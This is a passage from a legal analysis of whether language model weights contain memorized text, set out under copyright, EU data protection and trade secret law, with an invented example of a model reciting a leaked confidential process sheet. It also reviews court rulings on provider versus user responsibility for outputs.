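The Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026, when *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) described the case as still pending. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice, their ruling won't address weights. The Munich court would then not get the answer it expected. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it declined to refer its own questions to Luxembourg and pointed to the Hungarian case as the one that would settle them. The question might instead reach the Court of Justice through OpenAI's appeal.

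### Three arguments about what weights contain

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model contains the text it has memorized. In American copyright law, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". A hard disk holding a song is therefore a copy of the song, even though people need a machine to hear it. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that, for some texts, a near-exact copy can be reconstructed from a model's weights. They conclude that the weights have been a copy of those texts since training, whether or not the model ever outputs them.

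The argument covers only memorized text. Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have rejected the much wider claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data. They also explain that the well-known American rulings on training don't settle the matter, because those cases concern the copies in the training data, which the developers admit making and defend as fair use. No US court has yet decided whether the model itself is a copy.

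Lemley and Cooper predict that judges will take a functional approach and find a copy only if the work is "straightforward to extract" from the model. They start from the same technical facts (Cooper is an author of both papers) but think the statute and past cases offer little help, because copyright law has never had to classify a store of information that might or might not produce the work. They call the predicted outcome unsatisfying as policy and propose changes to the law. Lemley used to represent Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright suits but had no clients by July 2026. The prediction does not obviously favour developers, since it would make Llama 3.1 70B a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book.

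Critics of the Munich ruling deny that the weights are a copy. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the possibility of reconstructing a work as an infringement, even without a physical copy in the model. Roughly, the argument is that a copy has to record the work, whereas weights record statistical relationships between tokens. No weight or group of weights is the third line of a song, so no copy exists until the model outputs one. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* similarly argues that the court mislabelled memorization as reproduction. Other scholars, including Hofmann (cited in Förster 2026), agree with the court.

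Wyczik also objects that memorization is an incidental by-product that the developer did not seek. This seems the weaker objection. IPKat highlighted a remark in another advocate general's opinion that incidental copies are still copies, and suggested that it applies to memorization. The developer's lack of intent doesn't change what the weights contain, though it may affect the developer's liability for a secret.

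### Testing the arguments

A properly encrypted customer list looks like random noise, but a company that has both the file and the key has the list. So the fact that a model's weights look nothing like text doesn't show that they contain none.

Encryption also shows where Cooper and Grimmelmann's first premise needs care. In a cipher called the one-time pad, the key is as long as the message, and the right key can turn the same encrypted file into any message of that length. Whoever chooses the key can therefore supply the whole message. Similarly, a long, detailed prompt may contain much of the model's output, so it makes sense to ask how much the model added. When a prompt of a few words produces nearly all of a 304-page novel, the prompt can't have supplied the novel's text.

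**A compressed file.** A ZIP file is smaller than the document it holds because the program exploits regularities, for instance by giving frequent strings shorter codes. An MP3 file also permanently discards some of the sound. Both files are, in a sense, made of statistics, and both are copies. This is probably the strongest comparison against the critics, because they must then explain why one kind of statistical encoding is a copy and another isn't.

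Every file put into a ZIP archive can be recovered, while a language model can reproduce only a little of its training data. This difference is a reason to deny that the model contains its training data as a whole, but not to deny that it contains the passages it can reproduce.

A model can be compared to an actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart. The actor can produce the whole play on request, but nobody thinks the actor's brain infringes copyright in the plays it remembers. If the comparison holds, only the model's output should count as a copy, not its weights. The comparison is limited, though, because a company can duplicate weights exactly, sell them and post them online for download, and it can't do this with an actor. American law also requires a copy to be a "material object", a term that fits a file on a disk much better than a mind.

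Even if a court accepted the comparison, it might not help a developer that has someone's secret. American courts have often held that a former employee can misappropriate a customer list by remembering it. The Supreme Court of Washington did so in 1999 in *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker*, finding no difference between a written list and a memorized one.

Suppose a model, given the opening of a document, reproduces the next 50 tokens once in 5,000 tries on average, a probability of 0.0002. That is below the threshold Cooper and colleagues used for books.

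A passage that a model produces with a probability of one in 5,000 is still mostly in the weights. Picking out a passage to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits of extra information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is about 12 bits at one in 5,000, compared with about 53 for the most likely passage in one of the tested novels that the model was not trained on. If only 12 bits are missing, the model was very probably trained on the text or something very close to it.

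Cooper and Grimmelmann would presumably say that the model contains the passage, since a copy can be reconstructed, while the critics would say that it doesn't. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, the answer might depend on who has the weights. Extraction would be far from straightforward for a customer of a commercial chatbot, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and can search it systematically may find the passage quickly. It is odd for the same weights to contain a text on one computer and not on another, but the result makes some practical sense because it reflects the actual danger of disclosure.

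Some threshold is needed for saying that a model's weights contain a text, because being able to produce the text is too weak a test by itself. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 could produce any given 50-token passage, with a probability of one in 10²⁵⁰. Nobody would say that this program contains every secret in the world, because a person could find a secret in its output only by already knowing it. A better test is whether the model produces the text far more readily than a model that had never seen it would, without the prompt supplying the text.

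By that test, the Munich court was right about the lyrics, and the critics are wrong about strongly memorized text. Rare passages are harder to judge. A court that relies on simple prompts, as the Munich court did, will probably never learn of them, so in practice the rule may end up close to the one Lemley and Cooper predict. The process sheet came out in answer to an ordinary question, so the model contains it on every view except the critics'.

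### What data protection authorities think

A similar question arises under European data protection law about personal data, which is information that relates to an identifiable person. Personal data is in one way closer to secrets than copyrighted text is, because the law protects the information whatever its wording.

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and leaves only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, a person's rights to access, correction and deletion cover what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not the model itself. Unlawful training would not, by itself, make it unlawful to use the finished model.

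The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, directly or through queries, using all the means reasonably likely to be used. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, a company that later deploys it may also face legal problems, and the Board expects that company to make an appropriate check before deployment.

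Hamburg makes the same argument as the critics, in another field, and the example of the compressed file counts against it too. Novels have been extracted from models, which makes it hard to maintain that tokens and the relationships between them can't add up to a text. The Board's opinion also carries more legal weight than Hamburg's paper, because the Board can issue a binding decision against a national authority that departs from its opinion, while Hamburg offered its paper as a contribution to debate.

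The Board's test and Lemley and Cooper's both depend on how easily the information can be extracted, but the Board's threshold is much lower. Lemley and Cooper expect a court to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, whereas the Board finds personal data unless extraction is very unlikely. A passage that a model outputs once in 5,000 tries might well fall between the two thresholds. If that passage came from an article about a person's medical history, the model could contain the medical history under data protection law without containing the article under copyright law.

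### Does offering a model publish what it contains?

A company can have a copy of a text without publishing it. Putting a model on the market therefore raises the question of whether the company has offered the public everything the model memorized, or only the text that users actually get the model to output.

The Suno ruling points to the first answer. The Munich court prohibited communication to the public, in Conventus Law's words, "through the offering of the model", separately from communication through the outputs. Suno's customers use its model as an online service and never receive the weights. So on this approach, a provider can communicate a memorized work to the public even if nobody can download the model.

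EU law provides some support for this. It gives copyright owners control over making a work available "in such a way that members of the public may access" it from a place and at a time of their own choosing. The Court of Justice has long held that such access is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. If any subscriber can get a song by typing its title, the provider has arguably made the song available even if no subscriber has requested it.

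Szpunar's proposal in the Google case is narrower. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he proposes that a chatbot provider generally makes an article available when the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions on the subject. The proposal doesn't contradict the Suno ruling, because it concerns articles that Gemini looks up when a user asks a question, not memorized text. If a court applied the same test to weights, it would cover a song that the model reproduces whenever someone asks for it, but not a passage that appears once in 5,000 tries.

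Being able to retrieve a text with the right prompt also matters less for a secret than for a song. Millions of people can ask for a famous song by title, but hardly anyone outside the coatings maker knows that its process sheet exists, so a model could hold the sheet for years without anyone thinking to ask for it. An engineer may still come across it by accident, as the one in the example did. A court could reasonably ask whether an ordinary question on the subject brings out the text, rather than whether the right prompt would.

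When a developer releases a model's weights for download, recipients get whatever the weights contain, without the provider's output filters and with the means to search them thoroughly. If the weights are a copy of a text, publishing them distributes copies of that text in the ordinary sense of the word. American law gives copyright owners control over distributing copies to the public, but courts disagree about whether offering a copy counts as distribution without proof that anyone took it. For a popular open-weight model, download records would usually provide that proof.

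British law may also come to distinguish between distributing weights and selling access to them, though for a different reason. Stability AI brought weights into the UK only in the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, and kept the weights behind its web service on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026). If Getty wins its appeal, the download could infringe while the web service presumably would not. A developer could then avoid this kind of liability by keeping its weights outside the UK and selling access to them. Such a rule would protect the owner of a secret from the spread of the weights, but not from a model hosted abroad that discloses the secret over the internet.

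Under trade secret law, whether information is still secret depends on how many people in the trade know it or could readily find it out, so publication in the copyright sense does not decide the question.

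## When is the developer liable under trade secret law?

Under American law, a developer misappropriates a trade secret only if the information is still secret and the developer acquires, uses or discloses it. Usually, the developer must also have known, or had reason to know, that the secret reached it through a wrong or a mistake. Knowledge is the hardest part to prove, because a crawler can collect a document and the developer can train a model on it without anyone reading it.

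### What the statutes require

An American trade secret owner can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or under state law. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Congress largely copied its wording in the DTSA.

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also be valuable because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are proper means.

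A party that learns a secret by improper means is liable if it then uses or discloses it. Most developers will not have learned a secret that way, so an owner would more likely rely on one of the rules below. The names in the left column are informal.

| Rule | What the developer does | What it must know or have reason to know |
|---|---|---|
| Improper acquisition | Acquires the secret | That someone got it by improper means |
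| Tainted source | Uses or discloses it | That it came through someone who got it by improper means |
| Broken confidence | Uses or discloses it | That it came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy |
| Accident | Uses or discloses it | That it is a trade secret and reached the developer by accident or mistake; the developer must learn this before a "material change" of its position |

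*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a similar definition of a trade secret. Under Article 4(4), acquiring, using or disclosing a secret is unlawful if the party knew, or ought to have known, that it came from someone who was unlawfully using or disclosing it. Article 4(2) also prohibits unauthorised copying of files that contain a secret, but doesn't mention what the party knew.

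The United Kingdom implemented the Directive in 2018 and kept those rules after leaving the EU. They apply alongside the older English action for breach of confidence, where liability depends heavily on what the defendant knew. In *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a former employee was not liable even though her new business had used her old employer's secrets, because she did not know the secrets or know that a colleague was using them.

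### Does the developer acquire, use or disclose the secret?

American courts read "acquisition" to require more than ending up with a copy, as a developer does by crawling. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct, not just passive receipt of a secret. The judge quoted an earlier California court's explanation that acquiring a thing "implies conduct directed to that objective".

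Although sending out a crawler is hardly passive, the developer aims it at the web in general and not at any particular company's secrets, so under this reading it probably doesn't acquire the secrets that the crawler happens to collect. The answer could be different for a developer that buys a collection of leaked company files, or whose crawler gets past a login page, because that developer may have used improper means itself.

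The European rule is potentially much stricter. If crawling a leaked file counts as unauthorised copying under Article 4(2), the developer has acquired the secret unlawfully, even if it didn't know the file contained one. Any later use or disclosure is then unlawful too, because Article 4(3) covers anyone who acquired the secret unlawfully. The developer has two good arguments against this. Article 4(2) covers files "lawfully under the control of the trade secret holder", which hardly describes a stranger's copy on a public website, and copying a page that anyone may open is arguably not unauthorised. No court appears to have applied the article to crawling, so a developer with European customers can't be sure that not knowing about the secret is a defence.

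It is also unclear whether training is a "use" of the secret. The closest precedent is *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp* (Rushing, 2010), a California dispute over chip-design software. Silvaco claimed that Intel had used another company's software while knowing that Silvaco accused that company of building stolen source code into it. The court held that running the software was not a use of the secret code. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* recounts the court's analogy that baking a pie uses the recipe but eating it does not. Silvaco had admitted that Intel's copy of the program could not communicate the underlying source code.

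A developer is more like the baker than the diner, because it puts the document into the process that makes its product. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of American law, also supports a broad reading of "use" that covers any exploitation of a secret likely to harm the owner or enrich the defendant. The argument against use is that a developer that trains on the process sheet does not cure any coatings. It trains a model to predict text, and almost any other two pages would have worked as well. The argument for use becomes stronger once the developer sells a product that explains the process to people who do cure coatings. The Intel case also turned on the fact that Intel's software did not communicate the secret, whereas a model that recites the sheet does.

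When a model recites the sheet, the sheet's owner can also prove use more easily. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if xAI's case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what xAI's former employees allegedly took. Use is hard to prove when the secret is a training technique that only made a model somewhat better. An owner whose document the model repeats word for word has much better evidence, though the model may have learned the wording elsewhere.

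An answer that contains the sheet discloses it to whoever asked. If the developer rather than the user makes that disclosure, the developer's liability then depends on what it knew at the time.

### How much knowledge is enough?

To establish knowledge, an owner only has to prove that the developer should have known. Weintraub's *A Refresher on the Trade Secrets Doctrine, Part I* (2007) explains that this constructive knowledge is enough under the Uniform Act. The DTSA's phrase "reason to know" has the same effect.

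The xAI case shows that this standard can still be hard to meet. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of taking secrets about the Grok chatbot by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The second version focused on a senior engineer, named as Xuechen Li in Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and on a presentation Li gave to OpenAI engineers while being recruited.

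xAI alleged that the slides described its training methods in detail and that the first page carried the words "confidential material". It added that the interviewers were specialists who would have recognised the value of the information, and who had probably signed confidentiality agreements like Li's. Lin found this insufficient in June. The complaint did not establish that Li had shown the slides or read the label aloud. The interviewers could have taken "confidential" to refer to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment quiet. Even if they understood that it was xAI's information, they might not have been able to tell a trade secret from something merely sensitive. Lin dismissed the case without permission to amend it again.

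Lin contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which the defendant allegedly received a report that bore Genentech's name, was marked "Confidential" and "Internal Only", and came with an instruction not to show it to others. In a Delaware case described by the National Law Review, the background-screening company InformData argued that only an individual co-defendant had wrongfully acquired a rival's software. A magistrate judge recommended letting the claim against InformData proceed, because the complaint plausibly alleged that the company knew or had reason to know the software had been acquired by improper means.

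The xAI ruling is one trial judge's decision about what a complaint must contain. The process sheet has the coatings maker's name and the word "confidential" on it, so it is more like Genentech's report than Li's slides. That helps the coatings maker. But its case is weaker than xAI's in another way, because OpenAI's engineers heard the presentation, whereas nobody at the developer read the sheet.

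Trade secret statutes refer to knowledge about the particular secret. A court would therefore probably not hold a developer liable for training on a general-purpose crawl merely because the developer had reason to know that the crawl contained some secrets, such as passwords leaked in public code. American trademark law has a similar rule. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that eBay's general awareness of counterfeit jewellery on its site did not make it responsible for listings it didn't know about.

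The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If a tester notices the model reciting a document marked "confidential", or a reviewer reads a chat in which it does so, a court may treat the developer as having known from then on, which could be long before the owner writes to complain. Large developers employ many people who read outputs, so the owner's letter may not be the first notice.

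Liability is less clear when only software has "read" the document. Developers commonly run programs over their training data to remove passwords and personal details. Suppose one of these programs labelled the document as confidential and the developer trained on it anyway. The owner could argue that the developer had reason to know, since the label was in its own records and it chose not to look. But if labelling a document creates liability, developers are safer not running these programs, which is worse for owners generally. Courts can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the US Supreme Court did for patents in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Under that doctrine, the defendant must have believed that wrongdoing was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

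### Whose state of mind counts when software acts?

The best-known decision on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case about cryptocurrency. After a fault on Quoine's exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they resulted from a mistake. To win on that point, Quoine had to show that B2C2 had known about the mistake, but the program had made the trades automatically.

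The court asked whether the programmer had known, actually or constructively, that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the program's offer, and had meant to take advantage of this. According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the majority found that B2C2's programmer did not have the required knowledge. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices.

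It also matters when the developer had the knowledge. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes the trial judge, who considered what the programmer knew "when that program (or the relevant part of it) was written". WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the Court of Appeal extended this period up to the moment of the contract. By analogy, a court would ask what the developer's staff knew from the time they built the system until the model gave the answer in question, so a developer that knew nothing when it trained the model could still acquire the necessary knowledge later.

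*Quoine* is only a rough guide. It does not bind courts outside Singapore, and it concerned deterministic programs, which Clifford Chance defines as programs that always produce the same output from the same input and cannot develop their own responses. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price the program would offer if market data ran out, whereas nobody at a developer chooses the text of a model's answer. This makes it harder to attribute knowledge to the people who built the model, so a court might prefer something like Mance's approach and ask what a reasonable person would have realized on reading the sheet. If the sheet had another company's name and the word "confidential" on it, the answer would go against the developer.

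### What changes when the owner complains?

A letter from the owner removes much of this uncertainty. Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court* (2008) describes a dispute involving such a letter. Silvaco had obtained a judgment against the company that built Silvaco's stolen secrets into a design program. In 2003, Silvaco wrote to Cypress, which had bought the software, and demanded that it stop using the program, but Cypress continued. A developer that obtains a secret innocently and then learns of the owner's claim through a complaint about its model is in a similar position.

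The letter has to be specific. If an owner says only that a model contains "our confidential information", the developer might have as many innocent explanations as OpenAI had. An owner does better to identify the document, explain who leaked it and what duty of secrecy that person owed, and attach the chat in which the model reproduced it. Attaching the chat instead of the full document also avoids giving the developer anything its model hasn't already revealed.

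Notice makes a developer liable only for using or disclosing the secret afterwards. In the xAI case, Lin repeated that "mere possession" of a secret is not misappropriation. A developer that withdraws the model, or reliably stops it from producing the text, therefore has a good defence even if the weights still contain the secret. One that keeps serving the model unchanged risks knowingly disclosing the secret each time someone asks the right question.

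The accident rule applies only to a party that gets notice before a material change of position, so a developer that changed its position first may avoid liability. This limit is meant to protect people who committed themselves in good faith. In *Conmar v. Universal Slide Fastener* (1949), a federal appeals court refused relief against a zip-fastener manufacturer that had invested in machinery before it learned that the design was someone else's secret.

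A developer would say it changed its position by spending perhaps tens of millions of dollars on training. The owner would reply that the developer didn't spend this money in reliance on the process sheet, would have trained the same model without it, and can block the text at little cost. The owner seems to have the better argument where the developer hosts the model itself. But the DTSA doesn't expressly require reliance, so the developer's argument could still succeed.

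The owner may not need the accident rule, because the contractor who uploaded the sheet owed the coatings maker a duty of secrecy. The broken-confidence rule therefore also fits, and it has no exception for a change of position. The developer might object that the exception would then rarely matter, since many accidental leaks come from people who owe such a duty. But the statute joins the rules with "or", which suggests that an owner can rely on whichever one it can prove.

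A change of position could still affect what the owner recovers, because under the provisions reproduced in Fisher Phillips' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act*, a "material and prejudicial" change before notice can make an injunction or damages inequitable. The Directive's definition of unlawful use also has no exception for a change of position. Under Article 4(4), liability depends on what the developer knew at the time of each use or disclosure.

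### Is it still a secret?

All of this applies only if the information was still a trade secret after it was posted online. If it was not, the owner may have a claim against the person who leaked it but usually has none against those who use it afterwards.

Information is "generally known" when people in the relevant trade know it, even if the public does not. The Uniform Act's commentary gives the example of a metal-casting method that is not a secret because foundries know it well, though most people have never heard of it. Congress adopted the same approach in 2016, when it replaced "the public" in the federal definition with a person who can obtain economic value from the information. Information is "readily ascertainable" when such a person could easily find it, for example in a trade journal. California leaves this phrase out of its definition of a trade secret, and its courts treat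 ready ascertainability as a defence that the defendant must prove.

The first internet cases went against trade secret owners. In 1995, former members of the Church of Scientology posted its confidential scriptures to online discussion groups. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, a federal court in Virginia called texts that had been online for ten days "effectively part of the public domain". In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, a California judge was troubled that an anonymous person could destroy a valuable secret by posting it online, but reached much the same conclusion. The judge added that a defendant can't rely on its own improper posting to argue that the information is no longer secret, although it can rely on someone else's.

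The California court in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) was more forgiving. It said that posting a secret need not destroy it if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that competitors don't learn of it. The case was about a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs, and the owner of the secret lost because, as Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala* (2004) mentions, the information was widely known before the injunction. The court's rule still seems the better one, because a posted secret that nobody in the trade has noticed still gives its owner an advantage.

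*Laiwala* matters for leaked passwords and keys, the most common secrets in public code. The court overturned a conviction for stealing a "master key", partly because the licensor could have deactivated it, so there was no evidence that anyone else could profit from it. If a company can cancel a leaked key in minutes, the key may never have been a trade secret.

Information does not become generally known just because a model has memorized it, since a model is not a member of the trade. Its secrecy depends on how easily a competitor could extract it. If an ordinary question about anti-corrosion coatings reliably produced the process sheet, any coatings engineer could readily ascertain it, and the secret would not last long. A worse leak destroys the secret sooner, so it is important for the owner to act quickly.

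Open-weight models are the hardest case. Suppose that anyone can download a model that reproduces the sheet once in many tries. A defendant would argue that the sheet is now readily ascertainable:

- The weights are public, and nobody can recall the copies.
- A user can search them systematically.
- Studying a product is a lawful way to learn its secrets, both under the DTSA's exception for reverse engineering and under Article 3 of the Directive, which permits "testing of a product" that is available to the public.

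The owner would answer that "readily" excludes information that is hard to obtain. A competitor must first suspect that the sheet is in the model, then find a prompt that elicits it, and then identify the true version among many false ones, which in a coatings factory could mean running hundreds of trial batches. The drafters of the Uniform Act recognised that reverse engineering can be so lengthy and expensive that its result is itself a trade secret, which implies that information can be obtainable without being readily ascertainable.

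On these facts the owner is probably right. The owner's case would be weaker if the most likely continuation of an obvious prompt were the correct text, or if someone published a prompt that worked. A secret that is safe on the day a model is released may therefore not stay safe.

Owners must also keep taking reasonable measures to protect their secrets. Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, warns that a company may have a weak case if its measures include trusting an AI vendor's assurance that "models don't store data". Tishler relies on the disputed fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues, but the warning doesn't depend on that study's highest figures.

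### Has any court decided such a case?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a trade secret claim over text that a model repeated from its training data. Lawyers told Law360, in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, that AI companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. Those suits are mostly about who took a secret to a new employer, rather than what a model outputs to its users.

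The closest pending case may be the Association of Corporate Counsel's lawsuit against The L Suite, a legal technology company, filed in Delaware in September 2026. The association, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, alleges that The L Suite trained its AI tool, Lloyd, on the association's proprietary materials and advertised that users could access them through Lloyd (Law360, *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*). *L'ACC poursuit une legaltech pour son IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that one promotional demonstration brought up the association's benchmarking report, and that the association had been sending demand letters since May. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

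But the association is suing for trademark infringement, unfair competition and copyright infringement, not for misappropriation of trade secrets. A report that an association distributes to its members may be hard to call secret. Copyright also has an advantage over trade secret law when a model reproduces an owner's exact words, because the owner need not prove that a direct infringer knew anything. The coatings maker could claim copyright in the wording of its sheet, though not in the temperatures and proportions.

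Other owners of business data have relied on contracts. Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* describes a suit by the legal publisher Fastcase against Alexi, an AI company that had licensed its case-law database for internal research. Fastcase claims breach of contract and trademark infringement. A contract claim works only against a party to the contract, so the coatings maker could use one against its contractor but not against the developer.

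### The process sheet, before and after the letter

The table applies these rules to the invented example, assuming that the June letter is the developer's first notice, that the sheet is still secret and that any disclosure is the developer's, not the user's.

| What the developer does | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Crawls the sheet and trains on it | Probably not liable in the US; less certain in the EU | Probably liable if it trains a new model on the sheet |
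| Serves answers that contain the sheet | Probably not liable in the US; less certain in the EU | Probably liable |
| Keeps the weights but reliably blocks the sheet | No knowledge, so no reason to block it | Probably not liable |
| Publishes the weights for download | Probably not liable in the US, though the release may destroy the secret | Probably liable if others can extract the sheet |

The developer's best defence after June may be that the process is no longer secret. The contractor deleted only the original folder. If other programmers' copies are still public, and a search for anti-corrosion coatings finds them, a court could well conclude that competitors can readily ascertain the process. If the copies are unnoticed among millions of other files, *Bunner* favours the coatings maker. The rival's conduct is useful evidence here, because a manufacturer that needed the figures from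 an assistant, and then tried them in a trial batch, evidently didn't already know them.

The coatings maker should also have those copies taken down as soon as it learns of them. It can't be blamed for failing to act on a leak that its contractor concealed, but a court may blame it for delay after June.

Neither the DTSA nor the Directive gives the developer a fixed period to investigate. A court might accept that the developer had no reason to know until it had a few days to check the claim. But if the assistant gives the sheet to a second manufacturer in July and the developer waits until August, that argument will be much harder to make.

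## Is it the company or the person who typed the prompt that makes the disclosure?

A chatbot produces nothing until someone types a prompt, so AI companies often argue that the user is responsible for the output. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results and had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. Copyright owners reply that the company chose the training data, trained the model and runs it. A user can't make a model reproduce a long text that it never memorized, unless the prompt supplies the text.

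The developer in the invented example could make the same argument as OpenAI. If a court accepted it, the rival's engineer would be the only wrongdoer, whatever the developer knew after the June letter. Most rulings on this point so far are about copyright, where the dispute is over who made a copy. Trade secret law prohibits wrongly obtaining a secret as well as wrongly disclosing one, so the company and the user can both be liable for the same answer.

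### The provider's responsibility in Europe

The Munich Regional Court I held the provider responsible in both of GEMA's cases. In the first, it reasoned that OpenAI ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics, and was responsible for their architecture and the memorization, and that the prompts were simple and contributed little.

Suno had more facts to support its defense. According to Reed Smith (2026), GEMA's side had entered prompts repeatedly, in some instances more than 100 times. Suno argued that these prompts were complex and gradually refined, and therefore broke the chain of attribution. The court instead found them simple and open-ended, because they specified only the lyrics and musical style. It concluded that Suno's models had determined the substance of the outputs.

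GEMA's position was stronger because it sued over the music, which its prompts did not contain. If it had sued over the lyrics, Suno could have answered that GEMA typed them in itself. Repeating the prompts makes little difference, because picking the best of 100 outputs supplies less than seven bits of information, by the measure used earlier for rare passages, which is far too little to specify a melody.

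Both rulings emphasize how simple the prompts were, so an elaborate prompt might lead to a different result. Ahmed and colleagues made 5,179 attempts before GPT-4.1 began reciting *Harry Potter*, and a German court might well hold a user responsible for text obtained that way. OpenAI and Suno each developed their own models and offered the service, so the rulings don't settle who would be responsible if one company developed the model and another offered the service.

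The same issue is before the EU's highest court in *Like Company v Google*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider is the one reproducing the text. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, in which a user named the website and asked Gemini to summarize its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

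That user had chosen the source and the topic, so the argument for blaming the user is about as strong as it can be. Advocate General Szpunar still proposes to hold the provider responsible for an infringing use if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of his opinion. The second condition resembles the test that the Court set in 2021 for YouTube and other platforms whose users upload infringing files. Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

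For a leaked secret, the second condition would matter more, because Gemini is meant to look up news, but no assistant is sold to reproduce someone else's confidential process sheet. A provider that tests its model for confidential documents, filters its answers and acts on complaints would have a good defence under Szpunar's test. The Munich reasoning is stricter because it relies on who trained and designed the model, so safeguards would presumably not excuse a provider whose model still reproduced a song.

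### Volition and *Cox v. Sony* in the United States

American courts generally require "volitional conduct" for direct copyright infringement, meaning the defendant must be the one who did the copying. The idea comes from *Netcom*, the Scientology dispute, where the judge also ruled that an internet provider does not infringe merely because its system automatically copies what a subscriber posts. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its servers. A federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. An AI company would argue that typing a prompt is like pressing that button.

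But the cable customer knew which programme would be recorded, while the engineer didn't know the process sheet existed. In his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a copy shop, whose customers bring their own material, from a video-on-demand service, which also responds automatically but chooses the content it offers. A model's developer falls between the two, because it decides what to crawl but doesn't pick out individual documents. If a court required a deliberate choice of the particular text, it might find that neither the engineer nor the developer had made one.

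The question of who copies has become more important since the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over songs that its subscribers shared illegally. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of such sharing linked to its subscribers.

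In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, the Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The copyright owner must show that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Every Justice agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined the majority opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

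A general-purpose assistant has many lawful uses, and developers don't usually encourage customers to infringe. So if an American court decides that the user made the copy, the copyright owner will rarely have a claim against the provider, even after thousands of complaints. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* notes the possible implications for generative AI. The comparison is imperfect because Cox only carried songs that its subscribers already had, whereas an AI company supplies text that the user may never have seen. *Cox* also doesn't protect a company that a court finds to be the direct infringer.

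### Disclosing and acquiring are separate acts

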